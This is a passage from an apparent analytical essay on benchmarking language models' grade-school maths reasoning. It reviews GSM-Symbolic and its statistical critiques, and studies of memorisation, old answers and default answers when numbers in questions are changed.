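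The same reasoning explains at least part of the wider spread on longer questions. Because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, scores vary more as accuracy falls towards that level. But this may not explain all of the spread. Gemma 2 9B Instruct averaged 41.8% on the longest questions. At that accuracy, the standard deviation for sets of 100 questions with independent answers should be at most 4.9 points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report 6.0. Either those sets contained fewer than 100 questions or the answers within a set were not independent.

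With greedy sampling, the model always gives the same answer to the same question, so the only random step is the script's choice of names and numbers. An 80% chance of solving a template therefore means that the model solves 80% of its instances and fails the rest, and something about those instances makes the difference. The calculation shows that a 15-point spread between sets is unremarkable, but it doesn't explain why a model solves one instance of a template and fails another.

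Comparing answers within each template is more informative. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and counted the templates on which each was consistent. A model was consistent on a template if it got the original and all 50 new instances right, or all of them wrong. Gemma 2 27B was consistent on 56 of the 100 templates, and the first Gemma 7B on only 10. On the remaining templates, changing the names and numbers affected whether the model answered correctly, even though the same method should have worked.

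### Did accuracy really fall?

The difference in accuracy between the new instances and the original questions (the variant effect) needs its own test, because scores can vary between sets without being lower on average than the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 new scores differs from a fixed number, here the score on the originals. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the new scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, so their average has a standard error of 3/√50, or about 0.4, and a gap of one point would be statistically significant. But the test treats the score on the originals as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions.

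Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and the new questions. They found a significant difference at the 5% level for only 4 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new questions (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and phi-2), and Llama 3 8B did better. They then tested for a general trend using seven models at a time, one from each family, because related models aren't independent evidence. They found some evidence of a decline. It was significant at the 5% level but not at 1% for the set with the largest models, and weaker for the set with the smallest.

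In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They are replying to the later version of the critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They argue that an ideal reasoner either can or can't do a given kind of question, rather than having some probability of solving it. They imagine a pupil who sits a test of ten grade-school and ten high-school questions and can do only the grade-school ones. The pupil scores 50% every time, so they say it would be misleading to describe each answer as a coin toss.

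A model that reasoned in this way would solve every renamed version of the questions it had solved and fail every renamed version of the rest. Gemma 2 9B doesn't do this, even though renaming leaves the arithmetic unchanged. This seems a fair answer on consistency, and it agrees with the template counts above, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the t-test. The suggestion that the original questions leaked depends on the model doing worse on new numbers than on the published ones, and a model can be inconsistent without doing worse.

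The two sides also generalise to different things. With greedy sampling, a model's score on these particular 100 questions is certain, so treating the original score as fixed would be reasonable if the claim concerned only them. But the claim is about published questions in general, of which these 100 are a sample. Długosz and colleagues compare the mistake to one known to psychologists of language since 1973, in which researchers draw conclusions about a whole language from the particular words they happened to use.

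The test that Ivanova and colleagues chose errs in the opposite direction, because it doesn't account for every original question sharing a template with 50 of the new ones. A simple way to account for this is to treat the originals as a 51st set. Gemma 2 9B Instruct's 87% on the originals is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, a difference that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is weak evidence, and GPT-4o's score on the originals is almost exactly the same as its average on the new sets.

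The published scores also list five pairs of models in which the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions. Gemma 7B, for example, scored 50 on the original questions and its instruction-following version scored 33, yet both are listed at 25.6 ± 3.25 on the new ones. Two different models are very unlikely to match on both figures, so the table probably repeats one model's results in both rows.

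Two of the four significant differences that Ivanova and colleagues found depend on these repeated rows. When Długosz and colleagues reran Gemma 7B, it scored 48.0 on the original questions and 47.7 on the new ones, so its large decline disappeared. Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0 to 47.4, so its earlier improvement became a decline. Długosz and colleagues attribute the differences from the earlier figures mainly to changes in the models' files since 2024, and possibly to small details of the prompt. But the largest of these differences all involve the repeated rows.

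### A separate allowance for each template

Długosz and colleagues analysed their rerun with a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty. For one language model, the chance p of a right answer to a question from template t is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + uₜ

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new instance, a sets the general level, and uₜ is the "random effect", which adjusts for the difficulty of template t. The coefficient of interest, b, measures how much a new instance changes the odds of success after accounting for that difficulty. Its exponential is an odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no variant effect and below 1 if the model does worse on new instances.

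They used a bootstrap to find out how certain each estimate was. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, kept all the questions belonging to each one, and fitted the regression again. They did this 2,000 times per model and discarded fits that didn't converge. Drawing whole templates matters because the 50 instances of one question are not independent evidence. If nearly all the estimates of b fall on one side of zero, the effect doesn't depend on a few unusual templates.

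Eight of the 20 models did worse on the new instances by a statistically significant margin, and none did significantly better. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one false alarm is expected by chance, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. Only phi-2's drop remained significant after the correction.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect, though. Accuracy on the new instances was lower for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a real decline of that size is easy to miss in any one model. But the 19 declines are not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have convenient numbers, every model would do better on them. The decline on these templates is probably real for several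 models, but it is modest, and its cause is a separate question.

All 20 models have downloadable weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. GPT-4o, the strongest conventional model in the original study, barely declined.

### Larger numbers in the new questions

One possible cause is arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges close to the original values so that the test would measure reasoning. But Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the example template in Mirzadeh's paper, about a collection of toys, couldn't produce the question it was based on. The original total is 62 and the answer is 14, while the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200.

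To estimate how much the paper's number ranges could lower accuracy, they gave two models plain additions of various lengths and calculated the chance of getting all three of the template's operations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the paper's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that fitted the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total decline of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These figures cover a single template, and plain additions may be harder or easier than the same sums inside a worked solution.

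Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B Instruct's worked solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They concluded that arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the large declines on the longest questions. But small error rates add up over several steps. At those rates, all the arithmetic in a solution with four independent steps would be correct about 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. The difference of 2.3 points is a noticeable part of a 7.9-point decline.

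Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the original and new questions across the entire test and found that the new questions tended to have larger numbers. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 12 percentage points.

They then gave every question a digit load, which is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in it as digits:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

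In the question about Nina's marbles, the numbers 9, 4 and 3 give a load of 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.48 = 2.03, and 640, 215 and 480 give 2.81 + 2.33 + 2.68 = 7.82. Making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the load. The measure is crude because it counts the number of Nina's blue marbles, which the solution never uses, and leaves out fractions and numbers spelled as words. It also doesn't distinguish subtractions that require borrowing from those that don't.

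Adding this load to the regression separates the effect of larger numbers from the effect of being a new instance. With the original prompt, larger numbers were associated with lower accuracy in four of the eight models. For phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%.

| Model | Originals (%) | New instances (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for digit load |
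|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

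The variant effect stopped being significant for four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues say that larger numbers account for significance in those cases, which is accurate but easy to misread. The effect shrank a great deal for Phi-3.5-mini, but for Gemma 2B it hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.49, and only just crossed the significance threshold. For Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B, the size of the numbers explains essentially none of the effect.

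### Five prompts and several ways of failing

Długosz and colleagues next changed the eight worked examples in the prompt and ran the eight models again. They used five formats:

- the original prompt, with its "Let's think step by step"
- a plain rewording of the same solutions
- a structured version, which first lists what is given and what to find, and then solves the problem
- a short Python function, which a computer runs to get the answer
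- a Python function with the same given, to-find and solution parts

The structured version helps bind each number to its description, because the model must write them together before using the number. The Python versions leave the calculation to the computer, which is a common way to separate mistakes in setting up a problem from mistakes in arithmetic.

The result is clearest for Phi-2, whose accuracy on the new instances rose from 39.7% with the original prompt to 66.6% with the short Python function, slightly above its 63.0% on the original questions. The effect of larger numbers also disappeared. Phi-2 could evidently set up many problems that it then failed to work out. Arithmetic errors may not explain the whole improvement, because with the original prompt the model also returned a considerable number of empty answers.

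Długosz and colleagues suspect weak binding in Gemma 2B because its variant effect survived the plain rewording but disappeared with the structured prompt. The scores provide little support for this explanation. From the plain rewording to the structured prompt, accuracy on new instances rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. The gap closed mostly because the model got nine fewer original questions right.

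Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral showed the effect only with the original wording, and larger numbers made no significant difference to them with that wording. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were reproducing patterns learned in training. Yet with the structured prompt, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on new instances rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, almost level with its 72.0% on the originals. So even if it had memorised the originals, it could solve most of the new versions when the examples were laid out differently. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format would produce the same results.

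Llama 3 8B had trouble with the format itself. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with the plain rewording and to 16% with the structured version, and many of its responses were empty. With the short Python function, its accuracy was 48%. Długosz and colleagues compare this to a person who fails at two tasks by attempting both at once. In this case, the tasks are following an unfamiliar layout and doing mathematics.

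In some wrong answers, the model miscalculates and then says the question contains an error. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 each did this after copying every number correctly. On the conference problem, Llama listed 29 engineers, 15 artists and 27 people who stayed, and correctly worked out that 11 people had left. It then wrote 11 − 27 = 16, subtracted 16 from 15 to get −1, and concluded that the question must contain an error. Mistral was given an instance of the toy template with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all. It added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order, and reported an error in the problem.

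### The irrelevant clause

The largest declines in the original study came from GSM-NoOp, a version in which each question has an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Their mistake was using the 5, which they had read correctly and matched to the right fruit.

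Ivanova and colleagues found this decline statistically significant for every model and called it the most interesting result in the paper. When Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples with eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the extra clause, the scores of several models hardly changed, but some weaker models improved considerably. That improvement remains unexplained.

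A possible defence of the models is that people don't usually mention small kiwis for no reason, so a reader might reasonably suppose that Oliver throws them away. A rerun in March 2026 tested this explanation on one model from the original study, GPT-4o, and two newer ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, 945 of which were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

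This makes ambiguity a plausible explanation for much of the original decline, though the audit was strict and may have removed some real failures. For example, it rejected a clause giving last month's sale price, on the grounds that either price might apply. That clause closely resembles one of Apple's own examples, in which a shopper asks what to pay now and is also told that prices were 10% lower last year. Apple's question is unambiguous, but o1-preview still subtracted the 10%. Using a language model as the judge also tends to keep clauses that language models can easily ignore. A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, and the two agreed only moderately better than chance. However, the result was the same with either selection.

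### Newer models

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) built templates from 248 of the 250 questions in MGSM, a translated selection from GSM8K, and tested models on five instances of each in nine languages. They switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. The table shows accuracy in percent when only the numbers change.

| Model | English, original | English, new numbers | Nine languages, original | Nine languages, new numbers |
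|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 93.5 | 79.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 92.7 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 87.7 | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6 | 81.6 | 71.6 | 59.2 |
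| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 65.9 |

Declines of 14 or 15 points in English are far too large to be due to chance with 1,240 new questions. They are also surprising, because GPT-4o lost nothing on GSM-Symbolic, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, lost 15 points on templates made from the same kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1 differ considerably in ability, yet all three scored between 81% and 84% on the new questions. The three models are unlikely to have memorised the originals to the same extent. It seems more likely that they all fail on the same group of templates, perhaps because of the size of the new numbers or the form of the answer. Scores for each template would show whether they do.

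Losses tended to be larger in languages with less training text. With new numbers, GPT-5 lost 4.0 points in English and 8.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. Changing the names usually made little difference. Xu and colleagues also found that the models' rankings depend on which instance of each question is used. When they averaged over several instances with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from third place to seventh. They recommend testing at least five instances of every question.

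*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, introduces RV-Bench, which covers harder mathematics. It has 230 templates with five instances each. Half the templates come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and half from programming exercises rewritten as mathematics. On the MATH half, DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 originals and 92.5% of the new instances. o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5%, and GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%. All three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

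Hong and colleagues also report how often a model got all five instances of a template right. This resembles pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts, except that the numbers change between attempts. If DeepSeek-R1's errors were scattered at random, it would get all five right on 68% of the templates (0.925⁵), but it did so on 85%. For GPT-4o, the expected share is 27% and the actual share is 57%. Errors therefore cluster heavily in particular templates, as they do in GSM-Symbolic.

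The researchers controlled the difficulty of each template by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors, but one of their examples shows how hard it is to control difficulty. The original problem gives a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, whose longest side is exactly 26, and asks for a cosine, which is 5/13. The template draws both short sides at random between 5 and 30. If they are 16 and 10, the longest side is √356. The geometry is the same, but the model now has to work out 16/√356 and round it to 0.85.

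Another of their measures tests more directly for signs of memorisation by counting the templates where a model solves the original but at most one of the five new instances. On the MATH half, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o each had seven such templates out of 115. A model that had memorised the published solution would behave like this, but so would one that needed the original's convenient numbers. The wrong answers could help distinguish these two explanations. A model that recalls the triangle problem might answer 0.38, the rounded value of 5/13, whatever the new sides are, whereas one that struggles with √356 should give other answers that change with the question.

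## Whether the answer follows the changed number

Accuracy treats 0.38 and 0.58 as equally wrong answers to the triangle problem, although only 0.38 matches the published solution. A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. Three models each answer four versions of the Alice puzzle that differ only in the number of sisters. The original version has 2 sisters.

| | 2 sisters | 5 sisters | 7 sisters | 12 sisters |
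|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three models score zero on the new questions. But Model B's answers change with the number of sisters, and its only mistake is leaving Alice out. The other two give the same answer whatever the number is. Model A would have looked like the best of the three on the original question alone.

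### Four kinds of wrong answer

Most wrong answers to a question with changed numbers fall into one of four groups:

- The old answer, which was right for the original numbers. Model A's 3 is an example.
- A wrong rule applied to the new number, like Model B's 5.
- A default, which the model gives whatever the number is, like Model C's 4.
- A near miss, where the model sets up the right calculation and slips, as when it works out 52 − 17 and gets 45.

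A wrong rule and a near miss both show that the new number affected the answer. An old answer or a default gives no sign of this, but the model may still have registered the new number before producing a familiar answer.

If a model answers 3 for every number of sisters, it may be recalling the published answer, or 3 may be its default for questions of this sort. A newly written template helps distinguish these explanations because it has no published answer. If the model still answers 3 each time, with every question asked in a fresh conversation, 3 is more likely to be a default.

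An answer of 5 with 5 sisters is ambiguous too, because the model could have left Alice out or added 1 to 5 incorrectly. The second is unlikely for a sum this easy, and the model's written working may show which mistake it made. The marble template better separates using the wrong method from making an arithmetic mistake, since adding 52 and 17 instead of subtracting gives 69, while a borrowing slip gives 45.

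In the published trials of the Alice puzzle, the usual wrong answer is the number of sisters given in the question. This is the same kind of answer as Model B's, because the models were mostly using the number they had been given.

### Choosing values that keep the answers apart

In the Alice puzzle with 4 brothers and 3 sisters, the right answer is 4, so a model that only repeated the number of brothers would be marked correct. The published variation with 4 brothers and 2 sisters has a similar weakness. Its right answer is 3, but Alice's brother also has 3 brothers, so a model that counted his brothers instead of his sisters would be marked correct.

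Suppose the number of sisters goes from 2 to 5. Then 6 is right, 3 is the old answer, and 5 suggests that the model used the new number wrongly. That reading of 5 depends on the number of brothers, though. With 4 brothers, a model could also reach 5 by swapping the two numbers and then correctly adding Alice to 4 sisters. Nine brothers would keep the likely answers apart:

| Answer | How a model could reach it |
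|---|---|
| 6 | Counts the 5 sisters and Alice (right) |
| 3 | Gives the old answer |
| 5 | Leaves Alice out |
| 9 | Gives the number of brothers |
| 10 | Swaps the two numbers, then adds Alice |
| 8 | Counts the brother's brothers |
| 14 | Adds the brothers and sisters |
| 4 | Subtracts the sisters from the brothers |

Every number of brothers from 1 to 8 makes at least two of these answers coincide. A family with nine brothers and five sisters is unusual, so a tester might prefer several ordinary families in which different pairs of answers coincide. Any explanation of the model's answers then has to fit all of the families. The script that fills in the template can also calculate the likely wrong answers in advance and reject values that make two of them equal.

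A small change can make it hard to tell recall from an arithmetic error. If a tester raises one number in a sum by 1, the correct answer also rises by 1, so a model that miscalculates by 1 may give the old answer and appear to have recalled it.

### Measuring the effect of a number

In 2022, Stolfo and colleagues measured how changing the numbers in a question affects a model's answers. They use T for the template, N for the list of numbers (here all the numbers, not just the number of brothers), G for the correct result and R for the model's answer. P(R | T, N) is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The tester replaces the numbers n with n′ and compares the old probabilities P with the new ones P′.

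The comparison uses two kinds of replacement. In the first, the right result changes. Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, then 35 among 5, so the answer goes from 3 to 7. In the second, it stays the same. A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each, then 65 buildings with 2 each, and the total is 130 both times. These give two averages, where δ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

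Total effect: TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from all permitted numbers

Direct effect: DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn only from numbers that give the same G

A good solver should have a high total effect and a low direct effect. The simpler version of δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Applied to some imaginary solvers, it gives these values:

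| Solver | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| Always one too high | 1 | 0 |
| Same answer every time | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the first number in the question | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Guesses at random | Near 1 | Near 1 |

This version picks out defaults and old answers, but it can't distinguish the right rule from a rule that is always one too high. Stolfo and colleagues therefore added a second version, which uses the probabilities of the old right result g and the new one g′:

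δ = ½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

If the probability of the old result falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the probability of the new result rises from 0.1 to 0.4, both fractions equal 3, and so does δ.

The researchers tested thirteen models from the GPT family. They rewrote each question as an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", and looked at the model's next token, so the models could not write out any working.

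Two mid-sized open models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, shifted some probability towards the right result but did not reliably choose it. On the second measure, the total effect was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX. But both models' most probable answer changed about as often when the right result stayed the same as when it changed.

OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003 did much better on questions with two numbers. It changed its answer in 17% of the cases where the right result stayed the same, and nearly every time the right result changed, a difference of 84 percentage points. With three numbers, it changed its answer in 87% of the cases where the right result stayed the same. Stolfo and colleagues call this brittleness. The term describes the output fairly but doesn't identify the cause. A model that has to solve a three-number problem in one step will often get it wrong,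 and its wrong answers will usually differ when the numbers do. Problems with the same result can also differ in difficulty, since 13 × 10 is easier than 65 × 2.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current models usually write out their working. Pairing the two changes is still useful. In the Alice puzzle, the answer should change with the number of sisters but not with the number of brothers. A model whose answer changes in both cases is responding to the numbers but using one that doesn't matter.

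### How often models give the old answer

The old-answer rate is the share of changed questions where a model gives the answer that was right before the change. It should leave out questions whose right answer stayed the same, since the old answer is still right there.

In an early test of this kind, in 2022, Google researchers changed the wording or the numbers of problems that Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, had solved. Minerva wasn't clearly more accurate on the originals, but the researchers didn't count how often it gave the old answer after the numbers changed.

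Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether answers follow a changed number, using school maths problems from MGSM in 11 languages. They tested three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. For each model, they kept only the questions it could solve at least once in ten attempts without writing any working, since recall is most likely on these. A script then changed one number in each question, usually by 1 or 2, skipping years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd".

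| Model size | English, no working | English, with working | All languages, no working | All languages, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 29–52% | 16–32% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 27–47% | 12–28% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 27–47% | 16–26% |

The table shows the share of questions on which the model gave the old answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked out new ones. The figures look high for models that mostly recalculate, but there are several reasons to think they overstate recall.

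Each model had ten attempts at each question, and the figures count a question if any of the ten gave the old answer. If every attempt had the same independent chance of giving the old answer, a chance of only about 3.5% per attempt would produce a rate of 30% per question (1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.30).

The edits were also very small, so some old answers may have been close to the new correct ones. Liu and colleagues gave the edited questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that about 10% still had the same correct answer. This affected some languages more than others, with Gemini repeating its original answer on 15% or 16% of the edited Japanese questions, compared with 7% to 10% of the English ones. Japanese also had some of the highest old-answer rates, so part of the apparent memorisation in Japanese probably comes from edits that didn't change the correct answer.

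Writing out the steps reduced the old-answer rate in every language for all three models. It may have led the models away from a remembered answer, or it may have prevented arithmetic slips that happened to land on the old answer. The published rates fit either explanation. They also don't show how many of the answers that didn't match the old one were right, because the study counted only matches.

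Larger changes to the numbers give a clearer result. *GeoLaux* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compiles geometry problems from recent Chinese high-school entrance exams. To check for memorisation, the team had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers in 159 of the shorter calculation problems, and people verified the results. In one problem, a diameter AB crosses a chord at E, with AE = 5 and BE = 1, and the length asked for is 3 + √2. The changed version doubles both given lengths, so the answer becomes 6 + 2√2. A model that still answers 3 + √2 is unlikely to have done so through a slip in calculation.

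| Model | Up to 4 steps: original / changed | 5 to 8 steps: original / changed | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% / 97.6% | 95.4% / 94.4% | 0% |
| o3 | 94.5% / 95.2% | 94.7% / 94.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95.2% / 95.2% | 84.5% / 86.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 89.7% / 85.4% | 82.3% / 79.8% | 1.3% |

GPT-4.1 gave the old answer most often, on 4 of 159 problems (2.5%). Fu and colleagues suggest that even these could be ordinary errors.

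The low rates on some problems have another explanation. The circle problem is multiple choice, and the changed version has new options that don't include 3 + √2, so a model that remembered the old answer couldn't have chosen it. The exam problems may never have been in the training data, in which case there was little to recall. That would matter in a study of memorisation. But the models also kept nearly all their accuracy, which is good evidence that they used the new numbers, since a model that ignored them could not have done so.

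The two studies are hard to compare directly because their edits differ in size, and because one rate counts any match in ten attempts while the other is a share of single answers. Knowing the share of wrong answers that match the old one would also help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro made so few errors on the geometry problems that its old-answer rate could not have been more than a few percent, whatever caused the errors.

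### Familiar arithmetic under a new rule

A model can use every number in a question and still fall back on something it learned in training. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) showed this in *MATHEMAGIC* by changing the rules of arithmetic but not the numbers. They took calculations from the solutions to GSM8K problems and applied one of nine rules, such as adding a constant to every result, swapping two operators or reversing the digits. If the rule is to add 5, then 123 + 10 makes 138. The prompt contained either the rule or only examples of it.

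The researchers sorted wrong answers into reversions to standard arithmetic, novel errors and answers in an unreadable format. In the fourfold sorting, a reversion, such as 133 in the example above, is a wrong rule applied to the given numbers, because a model can't reach 133 without using 123 and 10. It might be mistaken for an old answer because it comes from prior knowledge.

In 400 of the 2,025 questions, the standard answer was also correct under the changed notation, as it is for 2 + 2 when plus and times change places. Those questions couldn't show whether a model had reverted to the standard notation. Most models therefore scored close to 20% when given no examples and no stated rule. When O'Brien and colleagues removed those 400 questions, no model scored above 0.4%. The low scores weren't the models' fault, because the models were told only that the notation had changed, not how.

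The coincidences were especially common for the rule that rotates the digits of each number, where the standard answer was right 65% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on that rule stayed about the same however many examples the prompt included. It scored lower when the prompt stated the rule, so its success without the stated rule seems to have come mostly from ordinary arithmetic.

For most rules, giving Qwen2.5 72B more examples led to fewer reversions and more novel errors. The model was applying the new rule, sometimes incorrectly, and accuracy alone would show only part of that change.

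A control experiment measured how much the familiar meanings of operator symbols interfered. In one version, the usual symbols had exchanged meanings. In the other, letters stood for the operations, so that 5 A 4 might mean 5 + 4. After 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% right with the letters but about 44.5% with the exchanged symbols. The model could learn from examples which operation a symbol stood for, but it had difficulty setting aside a meaning it already knew.

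### The same answer to different puzzles

Defaults are easiest to see when a model gives the same answer to dozens of questions, as happened with a puzzle in *Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a picture of a grid of numbered dots and, in the text of the prompt, a list of dots to connect. The lines would form digits like those on a pocket calculator, and the model has to name the resulting number. The list is the main thing that changes from one puzzle to the next.

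Each level of difficulty had 100 puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 2023 to 60 of the four-digit puzzles and got none of the 100 right. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered 123 to half of the three-digit puzzles. Qwen VL 2.5 7B's most common answers at the three levels were 012, 0123 and 01234.

Sepehri and colleagues infer that models like these were not engaging with the puzzle. This seems right about the drawing, but Qwen's defaults did depend on the prompt, because they had as many digits as it asked for, so a default can depend on one number in a question without depending on another.

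A default answer also doesn't show that the model couldn't read the list. The model may give one when it has read the list but can't use it. When the researchers drew the lines on the three-digit puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got none right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98%, so imagining the lines wasn't Claude's only difficulty. Asking each model to repeat the list of dots would have tested reading more directly.

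Newer models have largely overcome the problem. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 98% at all three levels.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer that follows the changed number can still rest on faulty reasoning. In the geometry study, Fu and colleagues also had o4-mini judge every step of each solution. On the changed problems with 5 to 8 steps, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the right answer 86.8% of the time, but only 51.2% of its solutions had both a right answer and no faulty steps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 94.4% and 82.1%.

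Some of the gap may come from errors by the judge, o4-mini. In a manual check, 97.2% of its verdicts on individual steps were correct. Even if all its mistakes were independent false alarms, it would wrongly reject about 16% of flawless six-step solutions. Qwen's gap is more than twice what that would explain, so a model can evidently use the new numbers, reach the right answer and still make a false claim along the way.

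Memory can also contribute to an answer that follows the changed numbers. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) investigated this by having nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families predict properties such as solubility from a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure. To make recall harder, they multiplied the known values by −1 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They also tried hiding the name of the property and replacing the symbols in the structural code.

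Their test for recall checked whether a model that got the first two digits of a value right also got the third right. A model that has memorised the value should always do so, while one that is only estimating should do so about one time in ten. On three well-known chemistry datasets, the third digit was also right in 8% to 12% of these cases, so there was no sign that the models had memorised the exact values. For atomic weights, which they had certainly memorised, the figure was 97.7%.

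Busch and colleagues then disguised values that the models could already recall, including the boiling points of 45 compounds. The stronger models could still recover these values from examples after the inversion and rescaling, or when only the name was hidden. Doing both removed much of the recall, but it fell to chance only when the structural code was also disguised.

Ethanol boils at about 78°C, which becomes 61 on a scale where 0°C is 100 and 200°C is 0. A model that recognises boiling points in the examples can work out the scale, recall 78 and convert it to 61. Most of the information in that answer comes from memory, even though the answer follows the new scale exactly and 61 appears nowhere in the training data as ethanol's boiling point.

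The same thing could happen with the circle problem. A model that remembered 3 + √2 and noticed that the lengths had doubled could answer 6 + 2√2 without doing any geometry. The test would correctly show that the model had read the new numbers, but not that it could solve the problem. Changing the angle between the diameter and the chord would be a better test. Reducing it from 45° to 30° while keeping the original lengths makes the answer 4, which a model couldn't get by doubling or halving 3 + √2.

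## Where the error enters: copying, setting up or calculating

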